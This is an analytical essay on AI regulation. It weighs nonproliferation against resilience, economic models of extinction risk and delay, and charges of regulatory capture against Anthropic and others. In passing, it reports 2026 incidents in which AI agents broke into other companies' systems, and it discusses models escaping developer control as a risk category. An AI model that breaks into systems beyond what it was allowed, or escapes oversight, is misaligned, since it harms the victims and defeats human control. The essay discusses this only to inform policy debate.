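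Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about rules that limit who may have powerful AI, such as licences to build models, bans on open models and export controls on chips. They call this approach nonproliferation. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that it concentrates AI in a few companies and so creates single points of failure. If thousands of services run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, as the writers of computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' own researchers would then have the access that much safety research needs.

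Narayanan and Kapoor restated the case in May 2026, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, this time in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Inspectors can police nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor say that rival states can match the best models within months and that the public can soon use models nearly as good. To stop this, a government would have to restrict open models, and perhaps then the publication of research. They recall that the United States once treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, before courts and officials undid the restrictions and encryption became the basis of online banking.

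They would rather focus on resilience. Governments would pay to find flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and would screen orders for synthetic DNA. They point to programs such as fuzzers, which test software with huge numbers of unexpected inputs. For years, these tools have been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Anyone can download them, but defenders benefited most because they had better access to their own systems.

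Relying on one barrier is risky. Suppose a restriction on access stops 95 per cent of would-be attackers, while four independent downstream defences each stop half. The restriction lets 5 per cent through and the four defences together let through 6.25 per cent, so the restriction looks slightly better. But if someone steals the model and publishes it, the restriction stops nobody, whereas if one of the four defences fails, the other three still stop 87.5 per cent. A government that uses both approaches lets through only about 0.3 per cent while both are working, so it has a reason not to treat them as alternatives.

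Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also expect a difficult transition and concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience. A few months' delay has almost no value to a hospital unless it uses the time to repair its systems.

Resilience also works better against criminals than against a system that escapes its developers' control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as promoting open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They think such an AI is unlikely enough that these measures should be pursued cautiously for now, so the choice between the two approaches depends partly on how likely one thinks superintelligent AI is.

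### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a simple model to work out how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the wealth that AI might bring. In his example, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by about 10 per cent and brings a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see what the acceptable level of risk depends on.

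Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as the gain in consumption exceeds the expected loss of life. Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Society should continue while

*v* < *g* / *δ*.

With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, the limit is 10. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and an extra dollar matters less to them.

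How fast that rise happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number called *γ* (gamma). When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if *γ* is 1, and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's.

- If *γ* is 1, then *v* = 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction adds up to about 33 per cent.
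- If *γ* is 2, then *v* = 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is 57 per cent higher than today. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the limit falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should stop at once whichever value is right. People whose estimates of the yearly risk differ by only one percentage point can therefore disagree about whether to run AI for 40 years or never start.

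People on low incomes have more reason to accept risk in exchange for growth. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for the same growth, compared with about 1.7 per cent for the average American. Wealthy countries that slow AI down may therefore be imposing their own caution on poorer ones, although those that develop it quickly also expose poorer countries to the risk.

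Jones's second model treats the danger as a one-time risk taken when society adopts AI, and allows AI to lengthen lives. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. In the columns for longer lives, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited consumption, same lifespan | Unlimited consumption, longer lives |
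|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament was 3 per cent, which is below the highest risk that 10 per cent growth would justify when *γ* is 2, but above it when *γ* is 3.

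Longer lives can justify larger risks with AI because an extra year of life is worth about as much to a rich person as to a poor one, or more. Jones discounts future welfare at a rate that includes the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers his total discount rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent a year. This alone makes a 25 per cent risk acceptable, even without extra consumption. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mostly on medical advances, and cheaper goods and faster software add little to it.

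Giving more weight to the future widens the gap between the risk that is acceptable with longer lives and the risk that is acceptable without them. With unlimited consumption and *γ* at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy more of what people care about. If AI also lengthens lives, the lower rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because each later generation would live longer too.

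Jones does not claim to settle whether to stop AI. His model leaves out spending on safety, and it treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. Most important for regulation, he compares using AI with not using it, but most proposed rules would only delay it or change how companies build it. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he reported that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

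### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The value of a delay depends on what people learn during it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy that can adopt a new technology industry by industry. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to give it up. In their example, the initial probability of such a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a disaster is coming falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40.

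In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster once it seems safe. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage.

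Their result assumes that people learn whether the technology is dangerous simply by waiting, however few industries use it. Sceptics should question this assumption. Gans assumes instead that people learn by using the technology, which is Wildavsky's point in mathematical form. He calls the alternative "lab learning", and thinks it works better for drugs than for products whose effects depend on how millions of people respond to them. For example, a laboratory could not easily have shown how social media would affect teenagers.

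An example based on Gans's model shows how much this matters. Suppose AI brings $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods, and there is a 35 per cent chance that it also does $3 billion of damage in each. Without learning, adoption loses an average of $50 million a period, so a careful government would refuse it. Now suppose that full use in the first period is certain to reveal any harm, and that half as much use has half the chance of revealing it. In the second period, if the government has seen no harm, it expands AI. If it has seen harm, it withdraws AI where it can.

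| Use in the first period | Expected gain if AI can be withdrawn | Expected gain if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Half | $275 million | $100 million |
| Full | $600 million | −$100 million |

If the government can withdraw AI, it should adopt AI fully at once, even though AI loses money on average in the first period. If it cannot, a limited trial is better than full adoption or none. The sceptics' best case for speed therefore covers uses that people can stop, such as a tutoring program or a customer-service agent, but not open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

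Using AI also reveals its harms only if someone monitors for them. If full use has only a 20 per cent chance of revealing harm, the expected gain when AI can be withdrawn falls from $600 million to $40 million. Anyone who favours quick adoption for the sake of learning should therefore favour good monitoring too. Gans is considering harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument is much weaker for a harm so severe that it would leave no chance to learn from it and change course.

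### The people who die during a delay

Advocates of precaution can reply that society can usually recover a delayed benefit but cannot recover from extinction. If a rule delays a cancer drug by a year, everyone who gets cancer after that can still have it. This is a good reason to treat delay as less serious than extinction, but it doesn't help the people who die during that year. Society doesn't fully recover lost growth either. If AI would add one percentage point to annual growth, a year's delay would leave world output about 1 per cent lower in every later year than it would have been, a loss of roughly $1 trillion a year at today's level of output.

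Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the side of the people who would die waiting. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent AI might cure ageing. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone, building it raises their life expectancy when

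(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure rests almost entirely on the forecast of 1,400-year lives, for which there is much less evidence than for the agent break-ins of 2026. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, and hardly anyone would accept that. Some of the people Bostrom wants to save also don't want to be saved this way. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and so has a good deal to gain, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

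Bostrom finds that, under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He finds that waiting several years can be worthwhile when the initial risk is high and safety research is making steady progress.

His figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. On the generous assumption that AI would eventually prevent all such deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A month's delay for testing would have to lower it by about 0.06 points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, these thresholds would be a tenth as high. An advocate of a long pause has to argue that people would use the time to make AI that much safer, and nobody has measured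 how much safer they would make it.

These figures count only people who are already alive. Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might live in the future, and calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If only existing people count, the same reduction is worth a delay of about 16 months. Much of the disagreement about pausing AI may therefore be about whether to count future people, which no further evidence about AI will settle. An advocate whose argument depends on counting them should say so, because she is asking people who are ill now to wait for the sake of future generations.

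### What a light rule gives up

Few of these losses would follow from the lighter rules that legislators have proposed. A duty to report break-ins, for example, would not keep a model from a drug developer. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies that would help however AI develops. They also argue that society doesn't have to choose between regulating AI and spreading its use. After the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. Companies that don't know what the law requires may wait, so a clear rule can speed up adoption.

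Anyone who defends light rules this way concedes that the defense does not cover heavy ones. A halt to AI development would forgo medicine and economic growth that a reporting duty would barely affect. Light rules also add up. A developer might easily meet one reporting duty but need a large legal department to meet fifty slightly different ones. And a rule that is easy to follow because it barely changes what developers do will not prevent much harm.

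### Whether a rival state would get there first

Sceptics in the United States often say that regulation would give China the lead in AI. The worry is reasonable if China would take more risks or use its lead to threaten other countries, but it applies to some rules more than others. China required AI companies to report incidents before any American law did, so it is hard to see how a similar American duty would put American companies at a disadvantage.

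Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if a domestic company builds the most advanced AI first and 10 per cent if a rival does, and the rival has a 20 per cent chance of being first. The overall risk is then 6 per cent. A rule that cuts the domestic risk to 3 per cent lowers the overall risk unless it raises the rival's chance of being first above about 43 per cent. If the rule cuts the domestic risk only to 4.9 per cent, that threshold falls to about 22 per cent. On these figures, the rules to avoid are those that slow domestic companies down without making them much safer.

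The same worry is also a reason to seek an agreement. If both governments would rather slow down together, but each races because it expects the other to race, both accept a risk that neither wants. Racing harder does not solve this problem, but a treaty might. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons while each regarded the other as a deadly enemy.

However, advocates of a treaty have to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's point about verification. Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but would find it harder to tell what another country is training in its data centres. If rivals are only months behind, a country that stops alone for a year could lose its lead without making the world's most advanced AI any safer. Until governments can check on one another, a country acting alone has a much better case for incident reports and secure test environments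 than for a long halt.

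## Regulatory capture and the advantage of large firms

Rules that slow domestic companies may slow some more than others. Some sceptics think the largest AI developers ask for regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors more than themselves. They call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve all or part of the industry it governs.

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation from politicians in exchange for votes and money, and that the regulation mainly benefits those industries. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory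 Capture* (2026), the board approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years.

The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that self-interested supporters of a rule do best when they have sincere allies. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because the ban closed legal sellers every Sunday. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban. The Baptists may also have been right about alcohol, so the bootleggers' support does not make the rule a bad one.

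Federal meat inspection in the United States similarly gave large firms much of what they wanted while also giving the public inspected meat. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, which accuses AI companies of seeking capture, recounts that Chicago's large meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets. When Congress passed a new inspection law in 1906, the packers made sure taxpayers kept paying for the inspectors, and smaller competitors had to meet federal requirements too.

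People who accuse AI companies of capture usually combine three claims, which need different evidence:

- Rules cost small companies proportionately more. Evidence for this would be what companies of different sizes spend on compliance.
- Large companies write the rules. Drafts, amendments and lobbying records could show this.
- Large companies exaggerate the danger to get the rules. Private messages that contradict their public warnings would be good evidence.

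Any of these can be true while the others are false. A company that sincerely fears its own models might still draft a rule that ruins its competitors.

### Fixed costs

Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if the rule exempts companies below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | None |
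| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

A cost of 20 per cent of revenue could bankrupt the smallest company. The exemption removes that danger and caps the cost at 2 per cent, but a company at the threshold still pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest company does. The $10 million figure is illustrative, and some costs would grow with the number of models a company tests.

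Fines can also favour large companies. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The maximum is about 73 per cent of daily revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, but 0.7 per cent for one earning $50 billion. The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for a large developer of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so the maximum rises with the company's revenue.

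Small companies may also be less able to withstand delay. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's "AI czar" and now chairs his council of science advisers, compared federal testing of models before release to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

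Their wait would depend on how many models the agency has to test. Suppose it has two teams that each need a month per model, so it can test 24 a year. If developers submit 40 a year, the backlog grows by 16 a year, and after one year a new model has to wait eight months. If only the largest developers have to submit models, and they submit 20 a year, no lasting queue forms. Sacks's comparison is therefore a good argument against testing everyone's models with a small staff, but a weaker one against testing only a few companies' models.

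### Companies that a threshold leaves exposed

A company just below a $500 million revenue threshold has a reason not to grow. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million in revenue to pay for $10 million of compliance. It would be better off staying below the threshold until it could jump past $550 million, or selling itself to a larger company. Legislators can reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as companies grow.

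Sacks objects to the threshold in draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress. In a post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he pointed out that the draft defines frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models now use. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher.

Sacks is right that the computing threshold is low, but it may not be the draft's only condition. Anthropic had published the framework behind the draft in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would cover only developers that also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. If the draft keeps that condition, the low computing threshold does not affect a typical start-up. If it doesn't, Sacks's objection is strong.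 The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), says the bill puts the framework's ideas into legislative form, but mentions the size condition only when describing the framework.

Exempting small companies also becomes harder to defend as dangerous models become cheaper to build. Anthropic expects these models to need less computing power over time, and proposes eventually replacing the computing threshold with one based on capability. If a company with $50 million in revenue could then build a model that helps people make weapons, exempting it would defeat the purpose of the rule, but complying might cost the company a fifth of its revenue. A government could avoid that choice by paying for the tests itself.

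Developers of open models have a different problem, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A duty to do either would rule out the most capable open models, even those from a company that can afford auditors, such as Meta. Townhall regards Meta as the company most exposed to a federal approval process because of its open models, but also reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year.

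This dispute has continued over the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. He also complains that critics call the bill an attack on open models even though it would not restrict them in practice. His argument is sound for models that are dangerous, but a regulator could also use it against open models that are not, which would protect companies that sell access to closed ones.

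### Which rules the companies supported

One would expect the largest AI developers to support safety rules that plainly benefited them, but most opposed SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI were all against it, although Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). This is good evidence that a large company helped to write the bill, but it does little to show that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals, since the amendments made the bill lighter.

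The Decoder reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly support SB 53 the following year. OpenAI reportedly tried to put legal pressure on the law's supporters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that SB 53 was less rigid than SB 1047 and distinguished between large and small companies. He said Anthropic did not want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

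SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and lighter ones on smaller developers of frontier models. The heaviest duties apply to Google, OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic, so they are unlikely to give Anthropic an advantage over its main competitors. Anthropic may still have gained in other ways, since it already published much of what the law requires and benefits from a reputation for safety.

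Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and in 2026 other companies moved towards supporting some rules. Malone News reports that in September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation and endorsed four California bills. OpenAI wrote in an essay that "the AI policy window is open, for now". A sceptic can read this as an attempt to shape rules that had become likely, and that is probably part of the explanation. But it also means public pressure came before OpenAI's support.

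Spending on lobbying is harder to interpret. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In California it spent at least $90,000 in a year to promote building data centres, an ordinary commercial aim. A journalist quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* says that Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, and describes it as money against regulation. Such totals show that companies wanted influence, but we can't tell what they wanted it for without matching each payment to a bill.

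### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico revealed on 16 October 2026, is the best evidence that a company tried to write its own rules. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

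The bill would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave regulators less power to write rules and shut models down. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad".

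Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock also accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might not trust the executive branch with stronger powers. But a company worried only about safety would have less reason to ask Congress to override state reporting laws.

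The draft fits the claim that large companies write rules to suit themselves, but not that they do so to crush start-ups, since it would mainly protect Anthropic and its large competitors from regulators. Congress may find it hard to write AI rules without these companies' help. White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for AI, said that finding a way forward is impossible "without members of the industry".

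### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

In his best-known accusation, on 14 October 2025, Sacks said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought was harming start-ups. He was answering Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing".

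Five months earlier, Sacks had said that losing control of a superintelligent AI was a legitimate worry, but that people were exaggerating it beyond any evidence. By September 2026 he was calling imminent human extinction a "hoax". Between those statements, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The break-ins are some evidence about control, but they don't show that extinction is near.

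The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a similar charge. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model, he told an alarmed US senator on X that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating the senator and using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. More recently he told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will mediate what people read and see. This second concern is about a few companies capturing AI itself, which could happen with or without regulation.

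None of this is evidence that the companies disbelieve their own warnings. Tobacco companies' internal documents contradicted their public reassurances, but neither Sacks nor LeCun has produced internal documents that contradict AI companies' public warnings. Malone News reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent and acknowledged that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Such an admission could frighten investors and customers as well as legislators, which suggests that he is sincere, though not that his estimate is right.

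Anthropic has also played down danger when its own models caused it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, repeats a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Both lists are selective, but together they describe a company with mixed motives.

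A warning can also be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from fear of fire, but the danger is real. Sacks and LeCun have interests as well, since venture capitalists profit from lightly regulated start-ups and Meta built much of its AI strategy on open models. Finding out whether an AI model can help make a weapon requires testing the model, whoever gave the warning.

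### Amodei's outline of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", with five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
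3. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to build further models.
5. An agency would set capability levels and block models that reached them without adequate safeguards, even if they posed no imminent danger.

The last principle goes much further than the October draft, which required an imminent catastrophe. Amodei also wants states to remain largely free to adopt stronger protections, according to Common Dreams.

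Sacks called the regulatory capture obvious. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then close the market to competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also complained that Amodei discusses how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. That is a fair criticism of any plan that gives one agency a veto.

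Other critics think the outline is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, fear "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. Sacks also uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but he expects regulators to keep competitors out rather than let dangerous models through, and one regulator could do both.

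The waiting period does not clearly favour Anthropic. If Anthropic and OpenAI lead the industry, as Sacks says, a limit on using new models to build better ones would hold them back and give others time to catch up. One of Amodei's critics on X, quoted by Hot Air, instead thinks Anthropic wants its competitors to wait because it has fallen behind. Hot Air itself worries that the law would bind only American companies, while Chinese developers offer open models at a much lower price. If so, the rule would be a poor way to protect Anthropic unless the government also kept those models out.

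In a September post, Sacks wrote that if Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were really frightened, they should slow down without asking for a law. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Anthropic has since postponed training its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models. That is some of what Sacks asked for, although outsiders cannot tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready on time.

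But the test is unfair to a company that slows down only a little. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stops alone could soon lose its lead. Both sincere and cynical companies would want a rule that binds their competitors.

Bullock points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported is its own October draft, and he predicts that the company will go on opposing strong legislation. As a test, he proposes that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. Anthropic's answer, and what its lobbyists then do, would be much better evidence than another essay.

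### When blocking a rule is capture

Companies can also capture policy by keeping it weak. Daniel Carpenter calls this "corrosive capture" in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection he edited with David Moss. An industry that persuades Congress to override state laws and put little in their place has got what it wanted from the government, as Stigler's airlines did.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which many technology companies favoured. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt", according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. If Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence of capture, so is other companies' support for the ban. Some company benefits whether or not a rule is passed, so a legislature that did nothing whenever a company might benefit would never act.

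### Designs that resist capture

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. The break-even formula can illustrate the difference. The $10 billion rule in the earlier examples, which removes 10 per cent of the risk, breaks even at a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If lobbying adds $5 billion in lost competition and halves the rule's effectiveness, the rule breaks even at 3 per cent and may still be worthwhile. If lobbying leaves the rule removing only 0.1 per cent of the risk at the same $15 billion cost, no probability of catastrophe can justify it.

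Legislators can make strong capture less likely, though each method has a drawback.

| Design | How it limits capture | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only large developers | Start-ups avoid the fixed cost | A small developer may build a dangerous model |
| Assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund | Developers cannot choose or reward lenient ones | Evaluators may hope for jobs at the companies they inspect |
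| Make the rule expire | Legislators have to reconsider it | Companies may lobby to let a good rule lapse |
| Leave states free to go further | Influence over one agency is not enough | Companies may face many different requirements |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. The auditing and transparency duties in the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them.

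The choice of evaluators matters most for Amodei's plan. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The Accenture contract is the more ordinary problem, because a firm paid that much has a strong reason not to upset its client. Anthropic's October draft would have let developers pay their evaluators directly if the fee did not depend on the findings, but an evaluator could still expect to lose the contract over unfavorable findings. Cimino says Anthropic is considering how to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

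Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. AI evaluators would be harder to check, because no instrument can measure a model's danger as one can measure smoke. A legislature could still assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on large developers.

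The capture objection is therefore strong against a licence that every developer needs, especially if established companies help choose the inspectors, and against a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws. It has little force against a duty on the largest developers to report break-ins by their own agents, since this would cost start-ups nothing and the public would learn about failures the large developers might prefer to keep quiet.

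## Rules designed to produce evidence

Reports of break-ins would supply some of the evidence that sceptics say is missing. In their main argument, Casper and colleagues accept that AI policy should rest on evidence and conclude that the first regulations should produce it.

### Why ignorance can favour a rule

A process rule governs how developers work and what they document, while a substantive rule governs what they may build or release. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a duty to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. The argument has four steps:

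1. A mistaken substantive rule can do a lot of damage, so ignorance may be a good reason to postpone it, though not always a decisive one.
2. A mistaken process rule usually does little damage.
3. Process rules produce information, which is most useful when people know little.
4. Ignorance about AI's risks is therefore a reason to pass process rules now.

Numbers make the third step easier to judge. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that frontier models carry a 5 per cent risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and that otherwise they carry none. The average risk is 0.5 per cent. The $10 billion rule in the earlier examples breaks even at 1 per cent, so a government that knows nothing more should not pass it. If company reports revealed which case was true, the government would pass the rule only when the models were dangerous. It would then spend $10 billion to save an average of $50 billion,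 a net gain of $40 billion. Because that case has a 10 per cent chance of being true, the reports are worth $4 billion before anyone knows what they will show. Even if they had only a one in ten chance of revealing the danger if it existed, they would be worth $400 million, four times the cost of the light rule. These figures assume that there are no false alarms and that the government acts on what it learns.

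The line between process rules and substantive rules is not always clear. A duty to prove a model safe before releasing it blocks the release if the developer can't supply the proof, even though it may look like a process rule. A rule is a process rule if a company that does all the paperwork honestly and reports an alarming result may still go ahead. Otherwise, it is at least partly substantive and needs stronger evidence behind it.

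Casper and colleagues also use the distinction to defend thresholds based on cost or computing power, which Newsom disliked in SB 1047. If a process rule covers a company it shouldn't, that company does some unnecessary paperwork, so a crude threshold is tolerable until governments can evaluate models well. This is a good answer to the fear that thresholds will cover harmless models, but Newsom worried mainly that they would miss dangerous ones, and a reporting duty produces no evidence about models it doesn't cover.

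### Fifteen ways to collect evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives. One is a government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates models. Nine would require developers to produce documents, from a registration to a shutdown procedure. Two would give those documents to the public and regulators, and let courts compare a company's safety paperwork with its competitors'. The other three are labels on AI-generated content, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

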